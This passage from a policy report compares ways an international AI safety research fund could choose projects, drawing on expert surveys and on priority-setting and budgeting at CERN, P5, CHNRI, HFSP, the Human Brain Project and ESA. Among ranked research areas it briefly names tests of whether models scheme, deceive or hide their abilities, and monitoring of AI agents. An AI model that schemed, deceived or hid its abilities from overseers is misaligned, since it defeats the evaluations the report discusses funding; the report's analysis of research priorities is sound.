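O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. Multiplying favours areas that do fairly well on both. Averages of 5 and 2 give a score of 10, while two averages of 3.5 give 12.25.

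| Rank | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models scheme, deceive or persuade people, or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
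| 4 | Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Nine of the top 15 areas are about evaluating, detecting or monitoring harm. Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn ranked last. The respondents were optimistic, since 52 of the 53 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both statements.

### What one answer can change

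All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 3, the average would have been 4.33, the promise score would have been about 18.4 (4.33 × 4.25), and the area would have fallen from first place to sixth. The rank of tests of hacking ability is just as sensitive to one person's rating. If one of the four importance raters had answered two points lower, the score would have been 17.0, and the area would have dropped from fifth place to a tie for fourteenth.

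Scores are steadier for areas with more raters. Sixteen people rated work on detecting abilities that earlier tests had missed, which came sixth, and the same two-point change would have lowered its score by only half a point. No single answer could have moved an area from the bottom of the list to the top. So the survey is fair evidence that specialists prefer tests of dangerous abilities to learning theory, but a funder shouldn't give much weight to the difference between third place and thirteenth.

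The bigger weakness is that nobody ranked the whole list. Evaluation specialists rated evaluation and hardware specialists rated hardware, so an area could score well because specialists in that field rate generously. Researchers may also favour their own work, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge but could not check for because the responses were anonymous.

Respondents only had to say whether the reduction in risk was significant, so research that would save a thousand lives and research that would save a hundred million could both score a 5.

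### Where the raters agreed

O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much the answers varied within each area. The variances below are averages for importance and tractability, and a lower figure means closer agreement. They published scores for 76 areas, so the ranks are out of 76.

| Area | Raters | Variance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strongest agreement** | | | |
| Detecting abilities that earlier tests missed | 16 | 0.29 | 6 |
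| Security where several AI agents interact | 6–7 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Checking that interpretability methods work | 7–8 | 0.44 | 13 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14–15 | 0.45 | 14 |
| Monitoring and overseeing AI agents | 9 | 0.47 | 4 |
| **Weakest agreement** | | | |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 12 | 2.80 | 45 |
| Tracing which parts of a network do what | 6–7 | 2.56 | 60 |
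| Data-centre security | 7 | 2.21 | 34 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 5 | 2.00 | 62 |
| Tamper-proof hardware | 7 | 1.95 | 48 |

A variance of 0.29 means that answers typically lay about half a point from the average, while 2.80 means about 1.7 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. The five areas of strongest agreement are all in the top 15, partly because answers can't vary much when the average is close to 5. But the similar answers that 16 people gave about hidden abilities are still the best evidence of consensus in the survey.

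The disagreement over verifiable architectures matters for the European blueprint for joint development, which would fund networks with provable limits on their outputs. Twelve people rated the area's importance at a respectable average of 3.92, but their answers were so spread out that some must have thought it vital and others nearly useless. A committee that funded projects by average score would pass it over. That could be a mistake, because a fund meant to support several methods that would fail for different reasons needs some that divide opinion.

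Scoring each area separately can't show which methods would fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that many safety techniques plausibly share weaknesses. It considers iterated distillation and amplification, in which weaker AI systems help train stronger ones by breaking hard tasks into easier pieces, one of the two most promising exceptions. The paper warns that private laboratories are unlikely to accept the method's high cost, for fear of falling behind. The IAPS respondents ranked it 47th.

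### Ten million dollars and two years

The definition of tractability suits a foundation with a modest budget, and it lowers the ranking of anything slow or expensive. Access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights and how, tied for third on importance with an average score of 4.75, but it ranked 44th overall because its tractability score was only 2.75. Protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software scored 4.57 on importance and ranked 41st overall.

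Basic work on understanding models also scored lower for tractability than for importance. Research into how language models reason got a perfect 5.00 for importance, from three raters, but 3.50 for tractability. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report honestly what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability, and ranked 39th.

An international programme could consider larger and longer projects. Ten million dollars is about 1% of the private money promised to EFAI, the joint European laboratory, and governments can fund a project for more than two years. O'Brien and colleagues also separate the two kinds of project, recommending small grants for evaluation and monitoring, and coordinated programmes of two to five years for security. The projects that score low on their formula are often too expensive for a single funder, which is the usual reason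 for pooling money.

### What the ballot left out

IAPS deliberately limited its list to technical work on or around AI models, and left out governance and research on how AI and society affect each other. It based the list mainly on recent reviews of the field and revised it after consulting about 15 experts. Respondents still suggested 16 areas it had missed.

After the answers came in, O'Brien and colleagues dropped another 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings on either statement, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. They also dropped tests of whether AI can automate AI research, although such automation is the danger at the centre of Forethought's plan for a joint project. These omissions are weak evidence of how much specialists value the topics. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer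 science, and only one worked for a government.

A later exercise shows how much the results depend on the options specialists are given. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked 14 people from industry, government and civil society to rate the importance of 68 projects, some of which were policies. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI came first, and sharing intelligence on threats with AI laboratories came second. IAPS had excluded such policies in advance. Neither is a research topic that an international fund could pay for, but their high ratings suggest that specialists don't always see research as the most urgent need.

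### Rankings since the survey

Gekker and colleagues also calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing a project's importance by the work it would take and by the number of existing efforts plus one. If nine groups already work on a problem, a tenth group is credited with 10% of the benefit. Ranking projects by cost-effectiveness gave a very different list from ranking them by importance. An online library of security guidance came first on cost-effectiveness, although its importance score was only 8.75. Confidential computing, which protects a model's weights while it runs, came fourth on importance with 42.73, but its cost-effectiveness was just 0.02.

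Only two projects are in both top tens in the study by RAND, a research institute: protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and a framework for managing the risks of AI agents. The framework reached the top ten for importance only after the researchers merged some overlapping projects. Some of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security audits and tests, so they had a commercial interest in the auditing project. They disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias.

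A few changed answers could reorder this ranking too. Gekker and colleagues converted the five-point answers to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counted ten times as much as a 4. With 14 or fewer raters, changing one answer from 4 to 5 adds at least 6.4 points to a project's average. Two such changes would lift the tenth most important project above the first. Still, participants in both studies rated confidential computing as important but difficult, which makes it a stronger candidate for a large joint budget than either ranking suggests.

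Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about harms, but did not ask which research would help. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer several times and see one another's reasons in between. The experts could each name three of 24 risks as their main concerns. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% named and nearly three-quarters left out. Concentration of power followed with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%.

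Funders can set priorities without a vote. *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out what Schmidt Sciences, a large philanthropic organisation, wants to support. Its three aims are to understand and forecast why models pursue unintended goals, to develop tests and remedies that still work in new situations, and to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors, including groups of interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and $1–5 million, for one to three years.

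| Area | Rank in the IAPS survey | Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge | 1 | Included |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests | 2 | Excluded if they need a security clearance or dangerous materials |
| Debate between AI models as a form of oversight | 32 | Included |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 39 | Included |
| How training methods bias what a model learns | 75 | Included |
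| Fairness | Too few ratings | Excluded unless tied to the agenda's questions |
| Policy and governance | Not on the list | Excluded |

The lists agree on forecasting, and both give a lot of space to deception and risks from interacting agents. They differ most on basic science. Schmidt Sciences wants to know why models learn one solution rather than another. That question is near the bottom of the IAPS ranking, though only three people rated it there. Schmidt Sciences sends projects purely on interpretability to a separate pilot, which UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) describes as a search for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour by AI models.

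The exclusions partly reflect what a private funder can do. Schmidt Sciences may well consider tests for biological weapons vital, but governments control the clearances and dangerous materials needed for them. A public programme that copied the funder's agenda would leave out work that governments are best placed to do.

### Disagreements that evidence can settle

Some of these disputes are about facts. In early 2025, five raters disagreed sharply about research on limiting models' ability to do harm, and the area ranked 62nd. Since then, the experiment with filtering biological hazards out of training data has suggested that such limits can hold, so anyone who doubted this should now rate the area higher. Further experiments could show whether filtering works for other dangers.

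Other disputes are about which harms matter, and even the scales in these surveys depend on judgments about that. IAPS counted either 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage as severe, which works out at $100 million per death. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues counted either a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, which is $100,000 per death. Neither team meant these thresholds as prices, and Saeri and colleagues warn that the different harms at each level may not be equivalent. But the thresholds affect the results, because financial damage counts for a thousand times more, relative to deaths, on the Delphi scale than under the IAPS threshold. The Delphi scale also treats the global collapse of democracy as comparable to a million deaths, which is a value judgment that no experiment could settle.

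Saeri and colleagues make a similar distinction in their results. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to AI largely factual, so better data could reduce it. Disagreement about who should be responsible is mostly about values. On severity, the experts differed most over how likely a catastrophe is. That is a factual question, but with few past cases to learn from, more research may not settle it soon.

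What specialists mean by the name of a research field also depends on both their factual beliefs and their values. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that work can advance "alignment" in one sense of the word and set it back in another. They attribute this conflict to different beliefs about where the danger lies and different values. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds that safety and ethics researchers often use the same terms but differ in motivation and scope. Two delegations could therefore both vote for alignment research while wanting different projects.

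An international fund could ask specialists to estimate how likely each project is to succeed and how much it would reduce each type of harm. Each government would then decide how much weight to give to deaths, lost jobs or threats to democracy. A country worried mainly about biological weapons and one worried mainly about unemployment could use the same estimates and jointly pay for the projects that both ranked highly.

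## How established scientific bodies choose among projects

An international AI programme would need a procedure for turning expert opinion into a list of funded projects. Scientists in other fields have worked on this for decades. European particle physicists write a common strategy, and their American colleagues rank projects within a stated budget. Health researchers score proposals against published criteria, and an international biology fund lets teams choose their own topics and compete for funding. All four procedures have critics, but none has caused a revolt like the one in Europe's Human Brain Project, where a few leaders set the agenda themselves.

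### A common strategy for one machine

CERN's main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), will stop running in 2041. Its successor will take decades to plan and build, and will cost more than CERN's normal budget can cover, so Europe's physicists have to agree on a single machine. In March 2024 the CERN Council asked them to update the European Strategy for Particle Physics, which dates from 2005. It wanted a preferred collider and a ranked set of alternatives in case the preferred one proved infeasible or uncompetitive.

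Anyone in the field could make a proposal. *Physics Briefing Book* (de Blas, Dunford and colleagues, 2025) counts 266 submissions, some from individuals and others from whole national communities. More than 600 physicists debated them in Venice in June 2025. Nine working groups then compared the proposals using a common set of benchmark measurements and published the results in the briefing book that September. Another group checked costs, technical risks and timetables, and national communities sent in their final preferences.

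In December 2025, the 62 delegates of the European Strategy Group spent five days in Ascona, Switzerland, drafting recommendations for the CERN Council. The recommendations are not binding, according to CERN Courier's *European Strategy Group recommends FCC-ee* (2026). CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026) reports that the Council adopted the new strategy on 22 May 2026. The Council had asked for it 26 months earlier.

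The delegates chose the FCC-ee, a collider in a new 91-kilometre tunnel that would smash electrons into their antiparticles to study the Higgs boson and other particles. The physics communities of 24 of CERN's 25 member states supported it, according to the strategy secretary's slides (Jakobs (2026), in *European Strategy for Particle Physics*). The Council has not yet agreed to build it. CERN (2026) says that its managers must first work out a funding plan so that the Council can decide by 2028. The process will have taken about four years from the original request to a decision on construction.

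The physicists found it much harder to agree on a fallback. Some national communities wanted a cheaper or slower version of the FCC, some wanted a linear (straight) collider, and others wanted a smaller collider in the LHC's existing tunnel. Jakobs reports no consensus. The delegates settled on a reduced FCC-ee with two experiments instead of four, less power and no programme on the top quark, the heaviest known particle. *Conclusions from the 2026 update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (de Blas, 2026) shows how the group compared the options. The two scores in the table below are for precise measurements and for the search for new physics.

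| Collider | Cost (billion Swiss francs) | Physics scores | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC-ee | 15.3 | 22 and 23 | Preferred |
| Cut-down FCC-ee | 12.9 | 15 and 17 | Fallback |
| Linear collider, high energy (LCF550) | 14.8 | 15 and 17 | Not ranked |
| Linear collider, low energy (LCF250) | 9.4 | 10 and 16 | Not ranked |
| LEP3, in the LHC tunnel | 4.1 | 15 and 17 | Not ranked |

The fallback had the same scores as two other machines, including LEP3, which would cost less than a third as much. The fallback stood out because its tunnel could later house a far more powerful proton collider. Jakobs argues that none of the other options currently has a credible path to such high energies. That is a good reason to prefer the fallback if governments will eventually pay for the proton collider too. If they won't, LEP3 looks like much better value, although the delegates thought its programme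 too limited for a flagship.

Supporters of linear colliders also objected to how the delegates had picked the fallback. In *First Reflections on the Recommendations of the European Strategy Group*, List, Nakada and Stapnes (2025) point out that nobody had submitted the cut-down version, so the briefing book did not cover it and the working groups never assessed it. They add that the saving of about 15% is only half the uncertainty in the FCC-ee's cost estimate. A linear collider could start at 7 to 9 billion francs. All three hold posts in the team developing such a machine, but the facts support them here. According to the strategy secretary's figures, published a month after the recommendations, the cut-down collider would produce collisions at only 36% of the full machine's rate.

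The Council had asked for ranked alternatives, but the delegates offered only one, a variation on their preferred project, the FCC-ee. They left the remaining options unranked because the best choice would depend on why the FCC-ee could not go ahead. A shortage of money would also rule out the larger linear colliders, whereas a problem with the tunnel would mean first checking whether a different one near Geneva was feasible. If the Council rejects the plan, it will probably call a "light-weight" strategy process in 2028, so the other projects have not been permanently rejected. The delegates recommended further research on several of the technologies behind them.

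### How solid was the agreement?

Near-unanimous support for the FCC-ee came after an unusually bitter argument. In March 2025 Nature interviewed more than two dozen researchers, many of whom criticised the plan. Some disliked committing the field for so long, since the second machine would not open until about 2070. Jochen Schieck, an Austrian physicist on the CERN Council, said it would be "very unfair to impose a physics programme on my grandchildren". Others complained that CERN's managers had treated the FCC as their main plan after the previous strategy, from 2020, asked only for a feasibility study of it and deliberately left room for a linear collider.

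That study cost 113 million francs. CERN replied that it had spent almost three times as much on linear colliders over the years. Even so, the study probably helped the FCC-ee, because the delegates cited its well-defined scope and cost as a reason for choosing it. Whoever decides which projects get a detailed study has some influence over which one is chosen later, and this matters for any AI programme that begins with pilots.

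Some physicists also told Nature that they had felt pressured to back the FCC, on the grounds that governments don't fund scientists who bicker. Tatsuya Nakada, who chaired the 2013 strategy update and later co-wrote the objections to the fallback, thought this attitude was right once a community had reached a consensus, but dangerous while it was still debating. The count of 24 out of 25 may therefore overstate how many physicists prefer this machine on its merits.

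Funders also don't have to pay for what scientists agree on. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that the collider "has to be considered as not affordable" (Womersley, 2024, *Cern can't brush off German objections to flagship project*). Germany covers 21% of CERN's budget. Physicists used the strategy process to agree on what they wanted most, but they had no fixed budget to work within, so they never had to say what they would give up for it.

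### Ranking projects within a budget

About once a decade, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation ask a panel of physicists, known as P5, to plan the next ten years of American particle physics under budgets that the agencies specify. Any physicist can suggest projects beforehand through Snowmass, a planning exercise run by the American Physical Society. The latest panel also held town hall meetings and visited laboratories. It received its instructions in November 2022, after Snowmass had taken up much of the previous two years, and reported in December 2023.

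The agencies gave P5 two main budget scenarios. Bose (2024) describes the baseline as an initial increase that Congress had authorised, followed by growth of 3% a year to match expected inflation. The tighter scenario had no initial increase and growth of only 2% a year. With inflation at 3%, the tighter budget would buy about 9% less after ten years than at the start. Only around 30% of the money was for building new projects, since the rest had to pay for researchers and for running existing facilities.

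The proposals from Snowmass would have cost many times the budget. P5 grouped them by cost so that a $10 million experiment did not compete directly with a $1 billion telescope. A project above $250 million had to be unique, world-leading and capable of a discovery that would change the field. A project below $50 million could qualify by making a well-defined measurement, but it also had to offer good training for young scientists. According to P5's *Exploring the Quantum Universe* (2023), the panel ranked large and medium projects first by scientific merit and then by how mature their designs were. A separate group of experts checked the costs, risks and schedules of the large projects, so the panel did not have to rely on the proposers' own estimates.

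P5 then worked out what it would drop or postpone under each budget. P5's *Budgetary Considerations* includes these choices:

| Project | Baseline budget | Tighter budget |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs factory (a collider like the FCC-ee) | Join one abroad, don't build one at home | Contribute less to one abroad |
| Next dark-matter detectors | Fund one of two, and bid to host it | Pay less than half of one, outside the US |
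| Upgrades to DUNE, a neutrino experiment | A third detector and a stronger beam | The detector first, with the beam upgrade delayed |

The last column shows politicians what would be lost under the smaller budget. P5 warned that this budget would force the United States to give up its lead in several areas. The panel had an interest in making the smaller budget look bad, but it listed specific losses that others could check.

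P5 also gave most of the losing projects a reason and often a way to win support later. It liked the science of Spec-S5, a proposed survey of the sky, but considered the plan and its cost estimate too immature, so it recommended money for preparatory work. The second dark-matter detector could be reconsidered if another funder made a substantial contribution or if hints of a signal appeared in an experiment. A few projects that were too expensive could be scaled down and submitted to a new programme for small experiments. Researchers whose project has lost can use such conditions to decide whether to keep working on it.

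Scientists face pressure to look united here too. At a town hall meeting in April 2023, the panel's chair, Hitoshi Murayama, listed the elements of a successful P5 and warned on one slide that "Bickering scientists get nothing" (Murayama (2023), in *P5 Introduction*). A stated budget at least gives scientists something definite to agree on.

But it doesn't protect their choices. P5 had recommended CMB-S4, a set of telescopes in Chile and Antarctica for studying the oldest light in the universe. In July 2025 the two agencies announced that they could "no longer support" it, according to a statement from CMB-S4. A month later the government abolished the committee that had always overseen P5, along with five others. McKenzie (2025), in *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, reports that one general committee replaced all six and that the energy department's under secretary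 for science appoints its members. An international programme could protect its plans a little better, because no single government could abolish its panel, but any member could still stop paying.

### Weinberg's objection to expert panels

In both cases particle physicists judged particle physics. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had criticised this sort of arrangement in "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), complaining that the same people on a typical expert panel act as plaintiff, defendant, judge and jury. They can tell which project in their field is best, but they are unlikely to conclude that the field gets too much money.

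Weinberg proposed two kinds of criteria. The internal criteria are whether a field is ready for rapid progress and whether its researchers are competent, and specialists should judge both. The external criteria are the field's value for technology, society and the rest of science. He argued that outsiders should help judge these, and that a field has more scientific merit the more it helps neighbouring fields. When he applied the criteria to five fields, molecular biology did very well. High-energy physics did well on the internal criteria but poorly on the external ones, because he thought its results had little bearing on other sciences or human welfare.

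He did not say how much each criterion should count, so people who agreed with all of his judgments could still have ranked the fields differently. His scheme is most useful for deciding who should answer which question. For AI, specialists could say whether a method for monitoring agents is likely to work. Doctors, power-grid operators and users would have a better idea of how much it would help them.

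### Scoring by criteria

Global health researchers have turned a similar idea into a formula. Igor Rudan and colleagues developed the CHNRI method in the mid-2000s for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative, which wanted a fairer way to set priorities than asking a few prominent experts. The organisers first define the problem, such as reducing deaths from childhood pneumonia within ten years. They then invite many researchers to propose research questions, remove duplicates, and merge similar ones to make a single list.

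Experts score each idea without meeting to discuss it. The standard criteria are whether researchers could answer the question ethically, whether the result would be effective, whether health services could deliver it, how much disease it could prevent, and whether it would help disadvantaged people. Experts answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave blank anything outside their knowledge. An idea's score on each criterion is the average answer, expressed as a percentage.

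The overall score is a weighted average of the five:

*S* = (*w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₅*s*₅) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*₅)

*s* is the score on a criterion and *w* is its weight. The experts provide the scores, and a wider group, which can include patients, officials and members of the public, may set the weights. Suppose experts have scored three invented projects on childhood pneumonia as follows.

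| Project | Answerable | Effective | Deliverable | Disease prevented | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better training for village health workers | 90 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Cheaper oxygen equipment | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| A new vaccine | 60 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 50 |

If all the weights are 1, training wins. The order changes as the weight on preventing disease rises and the other four stay the same:

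| Project | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | **72.0** | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Oxygen | 71.0 | **70.8** | 70.7 |
| Vaccine | 66.0 | 70.0 | **72.9** |

Each project comes first under one set of weights, although the experts' answers stay the same. A minister who cares most about the number of children saved would choose the vaccine, and one who gives equal importance to fairness would choose training. Oxygen is never more than about two points behind the winner, so governments that could not agree on the weights might still agree to fund it. They would not see this if the programme published only one ranking.

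A CHNRI exercise usually takes months rather than years, because most of the work is online. Supporters of an unsuccessful idea can see which criteria it scored poorly on. A low score for deliverability, for example, might be a reason to redesign the project. Many organisers weight all the criteria equally, which is also a value judgment.

The method has weaknesses that matter for AI. Because it adds up scores, a safety method that nobody could ever use might rank well if it did well on everything else. Multiplying the scores, as O'Brien and colleagues did in their survey of AI specialists, penalizes such failings more. The basic CHNRI score also leaves out the cost of the research. Like the survey, it can't show which projects would fail together.

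### Letting teams choose the topic

The Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP) lets researchers propose any topic in basic life science and has no list of priority projects. Applicants must form small teams with laboratories in different countries, preferably on different continents. Japan proposed the program in the 1980s, and it has supported research since 1989 from an office in Strasbourg. More than a dozen countries and the EU pay for it.

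A team applying to the Human Frontier Science Program (HFSP) first sends a short letter of intent. Reviewers reject most of the letters and invite the remaining teams to write full proposals, which outside specialists and a committee of scientists assess. A board of trustees representing HFSP's members makes the final awards about a year after the letters are due. The grants usually last three years. HFSP looks for new collaborations that combine different kinds of expertise, such as a physicist working with a cell biologist. Applicants don't need preliminary results, which makes it easier to fund untried ideas.

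Only a few per cent of the teams that send letters get a grant. Rejection does much less harm here than under a strategy like the one in particle physics, which can sideline a losing project for a decade. Most rejected teams will have spent little time on their application, because the letter is short, and they can try again the following year.

Open competition of this kind suits members who want to collaborate without agreeing on an agenda. They only need to agree on the field and the rules, and reviewers can compare proposals on merit. But nobody can guarantee that the winners will cover a particular problem. If governments urgently needed a reliable test for whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, they might get excellent projects on other subjects instead. They could hold a competition on that problem alone, but they would then be setting part of the agenda themselves.

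### The Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project also began with a competition. The European Commission funded six pilots for very large research projects and chose two in January 2013. One was a project led by Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, to simulate the human brain on supercomputers. The partners expected to spend about €1 billion over ten years. A small group of leaders then decided what belonged in the project. Other neuroscientists could apply for some of the money, but only for work that fitted the plan.

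Many neuroscientists doubted that anybody knew enough about the brain to simulate it, as the Human Brain Project, funded by the European Commission, aimed to do. In 2014 the project's leaders cut cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core of the next phase. That July, more than 150 scientists sent the Commission an open letter, and several hundred more signed it later. They asked for an independent review of the project's science and management, and threatened to boycott the project if the Commission refused.

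The Commission's reviewers backed the project's overall direction but asked for changes. The partners brought in a mediator, Wolfgang Marquardt, who headed the Jülich research centre in Germany. His committee reported in March 2015, eight months after the letter, and largely agreed with the critics. It found that Markram sat on both the decision-making bodies and the boards meant to advise them. The committee recommended returning cognitive neuroscience to the project's core and giving the project more independent management.

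The project replaced its three-man executive board and shifted its focus from simulating a whole brain to shared databases, brain maps and software, which became a research platform called EBRAINS. The project had cost about €600 million when it ended in September 2023. Some of its tools were useful to neuroscientists who had never believed in the original goal.

Expert reviewers had picked the project, so this was only partly a case of politicians ignoring scientists. The trouble arose because the Commission made one big decision about a contested approach and then gave its supporters control of the details. Those who lost out had nowhere to appeal inside the project, so they went to the newspapers. P5 publishes a reason for each exclusion and what might reverse it. Doing the same here would not have satisfied all of them, but it would have made it harder for the leaders to cut an entire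 field.

### What carries over to AI

Particle physicists must agree on one collider because a partly built one is useless. Those who preferred a different design have a reason to support the chosen one, since the alternative may be no collider at all. AI researchers have no such instrument, so an AI programme could support several approaches and would not need almost every country to prefer the same one. The risk is that members, with nothing forcing them to choose, keep adding topics, as happened with the 21 unranked topics in the Singapore Consensus.

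P5's procedure probably transfers best because a stated budget would create the pressure to choose that an AI agenda otherwise lacks. Governments could ask a panel what it would fund with €50 million, €200 million or €1 billion a year. The topics it would still fund at €50 million would be its highest priorities. Its answers would also show whether extra money would go to better tests and monitoring or mostly to training large models, which is what supporters of narrow and joint-development agendas disagree about. Governments could then use CHNRI-style scores to identify projects that do well under every government's weights.

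Choosing the panel's members would be harder. Physicists know roughly who belongs to their national community, so CERN could ask each community what it wanted. AI has no such settled community. Computer scientists, economists and lawyers all have a claim to be heard, and many of the people who know most about advanced systems work for companies that would gain or lose from the decisions. The panel could follow Weinberg and consider a project's technical feasibility separately from its value. Company researchers could give evidence on feasibility, while people without a commercial interest judged the project's value and voted.

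Speed is another difference. Europe's physicists took 26 months to update their strategy for a machine that might run from the mid-2040s. The contributors to the Singapore Consensus met again after only 13 months and decided their list needed a new area. A slow process is acceptable for a computing centre or a long study of users, since either would last for years. For tests of the latest models, an AI fund would need even faster calls for proposals than HFSP's, perhaps with a decision two or three months after a short proposal is submitted.

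The Human Brain Project is a warning especially for the European blueprint for joint development. If a programme director under the blueprint dropped an unfashionable approach that other scientists considered essential, those scientists could complain to the Mission Alignment Board, but the board could not restore the money. A modest change would let the board suspend such a cut until outside reviewers had examined it, which would be much quicker than relying on an open letter.

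## How budgets are raised and what they do to the agenda

Once scientists agree on a list of projects, governments have to pay for them, and how they split the cost affects which projects go ahead. CERN requires every member to contribute to the whole programme. The European Space Agency (ESA) lets its members choose most of what they fund. At ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in southern France, members pay mainly by building parts of the machine.

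### One bill for every member

For 2026, CERN is asking its 25 member states for 1.23 billion Swiss francs, divided according to national income. Germany pays 252 million francs (20.4%), Britain 186 million (15.1%), France 160 million (13.0%) and Estonia about 2 million. Each state has one vote on the council, regardless of how much it pays.

No CERN member can hold back its share of an experiment it dislikes. This protects research that brings no country an obvious return, such as precise measurements of the Higgs boson. But a member that objects to a large project has to oppose the project as a whole, as Germany did when it called CERN's proposed new collider unaffordable. The collider would cost 15.3 billion francs, more than twelve years of contributions from all members.

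CERN also tracks which countries get its contracts. According to CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, a country is "poorly balanced" if its share of supply contracts is smaller than its share of the budget. The calculation does not cover which experiments CERN runs.

### Core and optional programmes in space

Every ESA member pays for the agency's core work in proportion to the size of its economy, according to ESA's *Funding*. The core includes space science, studies of future projects and basic technology research. Earth observation, telecommunications, navigation, rockets and the International Space Station are optional. The Space Review puts the core at about 20% of the budget. Germany's latest commitment of €5.1 billion includes about €1.3 billion for the core, according to DLR's *ESA Council meeting at Ministerial level 2025 in Bremen* (2025).

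ESA's members must agree unanimously on the size of the core budget, which they set for five years at a time. One country therefore can't cut the funding for a space telescope it dislikes, but it can block an increase. A majority of all members must first accept an optional programme as an ESA project. Countries that don't want to take part then opt out and lose their vote on it. By default the rest split the cost by income, though they can agree on other shares, and in practice each largely chooses its own amount. If the cost rises by more than 20%, any of them may leave.

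In November 2025 ministers committed a record €22.1 billion to ESA for three years, up from €16.9 billion. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) lists what each country pledged to each optional programme. The amounts below are in millions of euros, and those for some programmes are in earlier years' prices.

| Programme | Wanted | Pledged | Main contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
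| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | Germany and Italy, 58% |
| Moonlight (communications and navigation at the Moon) | 393 | 305 | Italy and Britain, 91% |
| A more powerful engine for the Vega rocket | 262 | 161 | Italy, 87% |
| Earth observation for resilience, first phase | 100 | 167 | Poland, 33% |
| ESCA+, another part of the same programme | 325 | 325 | Spain, 100% |

Germany and France gave nothing to Moonlight or the Vega engine, and both programmes fell well short of the funding sought. Italy, whose industry builds Vega, paid for most of what remained of the engine programme. The countries in Moonlight also decided against adding a proposed new element. Spain got ESCA+ even though no other country contributed.

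Rockets did better than exploration. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* reports that members pledged over €4.4 billion for space transportation, when ESA had asked for just under €3.9 billion. Governments want their own access to space, and several have rocket companies at home that could win the contracts. Optional funding forced the exploration programme to scale back its plans, but it still received more than in the previous three years.

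A country can cut its total contribution to ESA and still protect a project it favours, which CERN's rules would not allow. Britain's share of ESA's budget fell from 11.2% to 7.7%, yet it pledged €132 million to a space-weather mission, nearly half of the total pledged by all participants.

### Three countries and a model

An invented example shows how the choice between core and optional funding could affect an AI agenda. Suppose countries A, B and C have 60%, 30% and 10% of their combined income. They split a core budget of 100 for testing and monitoring AI systems by income, so they pay 60, 30 and 10. Each is willing to spend the same amount again on optional programmes, and the countries that join a programme split its cost by income.

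| Optional programme | Cost | A, B and C pay if all join | B and C pay if A declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | 60 | 36, 18 and 6 | 45 and 15 |
| Long study of people who use AI | 20 | 12, 6 and 2 | 15 and 5 |
| Tools for farms and clinics | 20 | 12, 6 and 2 | 15 and 5 |

If everyone joins, the three programmes cost exactly what the countries are willing to spend. If A declines all three, B and C have only 40 between them. They can't afford the model, because it would cost B 45 and B's limit is 30. They can afford the other two programmes with nothing to spare. The model would then go unfunded because of its cost, even if scientists in all three countries had ranked it first.

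A might instead decline only the model, perhaps because it already has leading AI companies. B and C would then spend 16 on the other two programmes and have 24 left, enough for a model 40% of the planned size. That might be enough for studying how AI systems work internally, but it would be a poor substitute for the planned one if the aim was to compete with A's companies.

A could also pay for any one of these programmes alone, as Spain did with ESCA+, while C would need a partner to pay for even the cheapest. Optional funding therefore gives the largest member a lot of influence over the agenda, even though it gets no extra votes.

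The core budget of 100 remains in every case. So research that benefits everyone but brings no country contracts or prestige, such as a shared record of AI incidents, belongs in the core. The optional part suits work that only some members want, such as language tools, or that some would never agree to fund, such as a large model. Countries would probably argue hard over which work belongs in which part, and if they copied ESA's unanimity rule, C could stop the core from growing.

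### Fair return

ESA's members also expect their money back in contracts. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* defines the industrial return coefficient as a country's share of the weighted value of contracts divided by its share of contributions:

return coefficient = share of contracts / share of contributions

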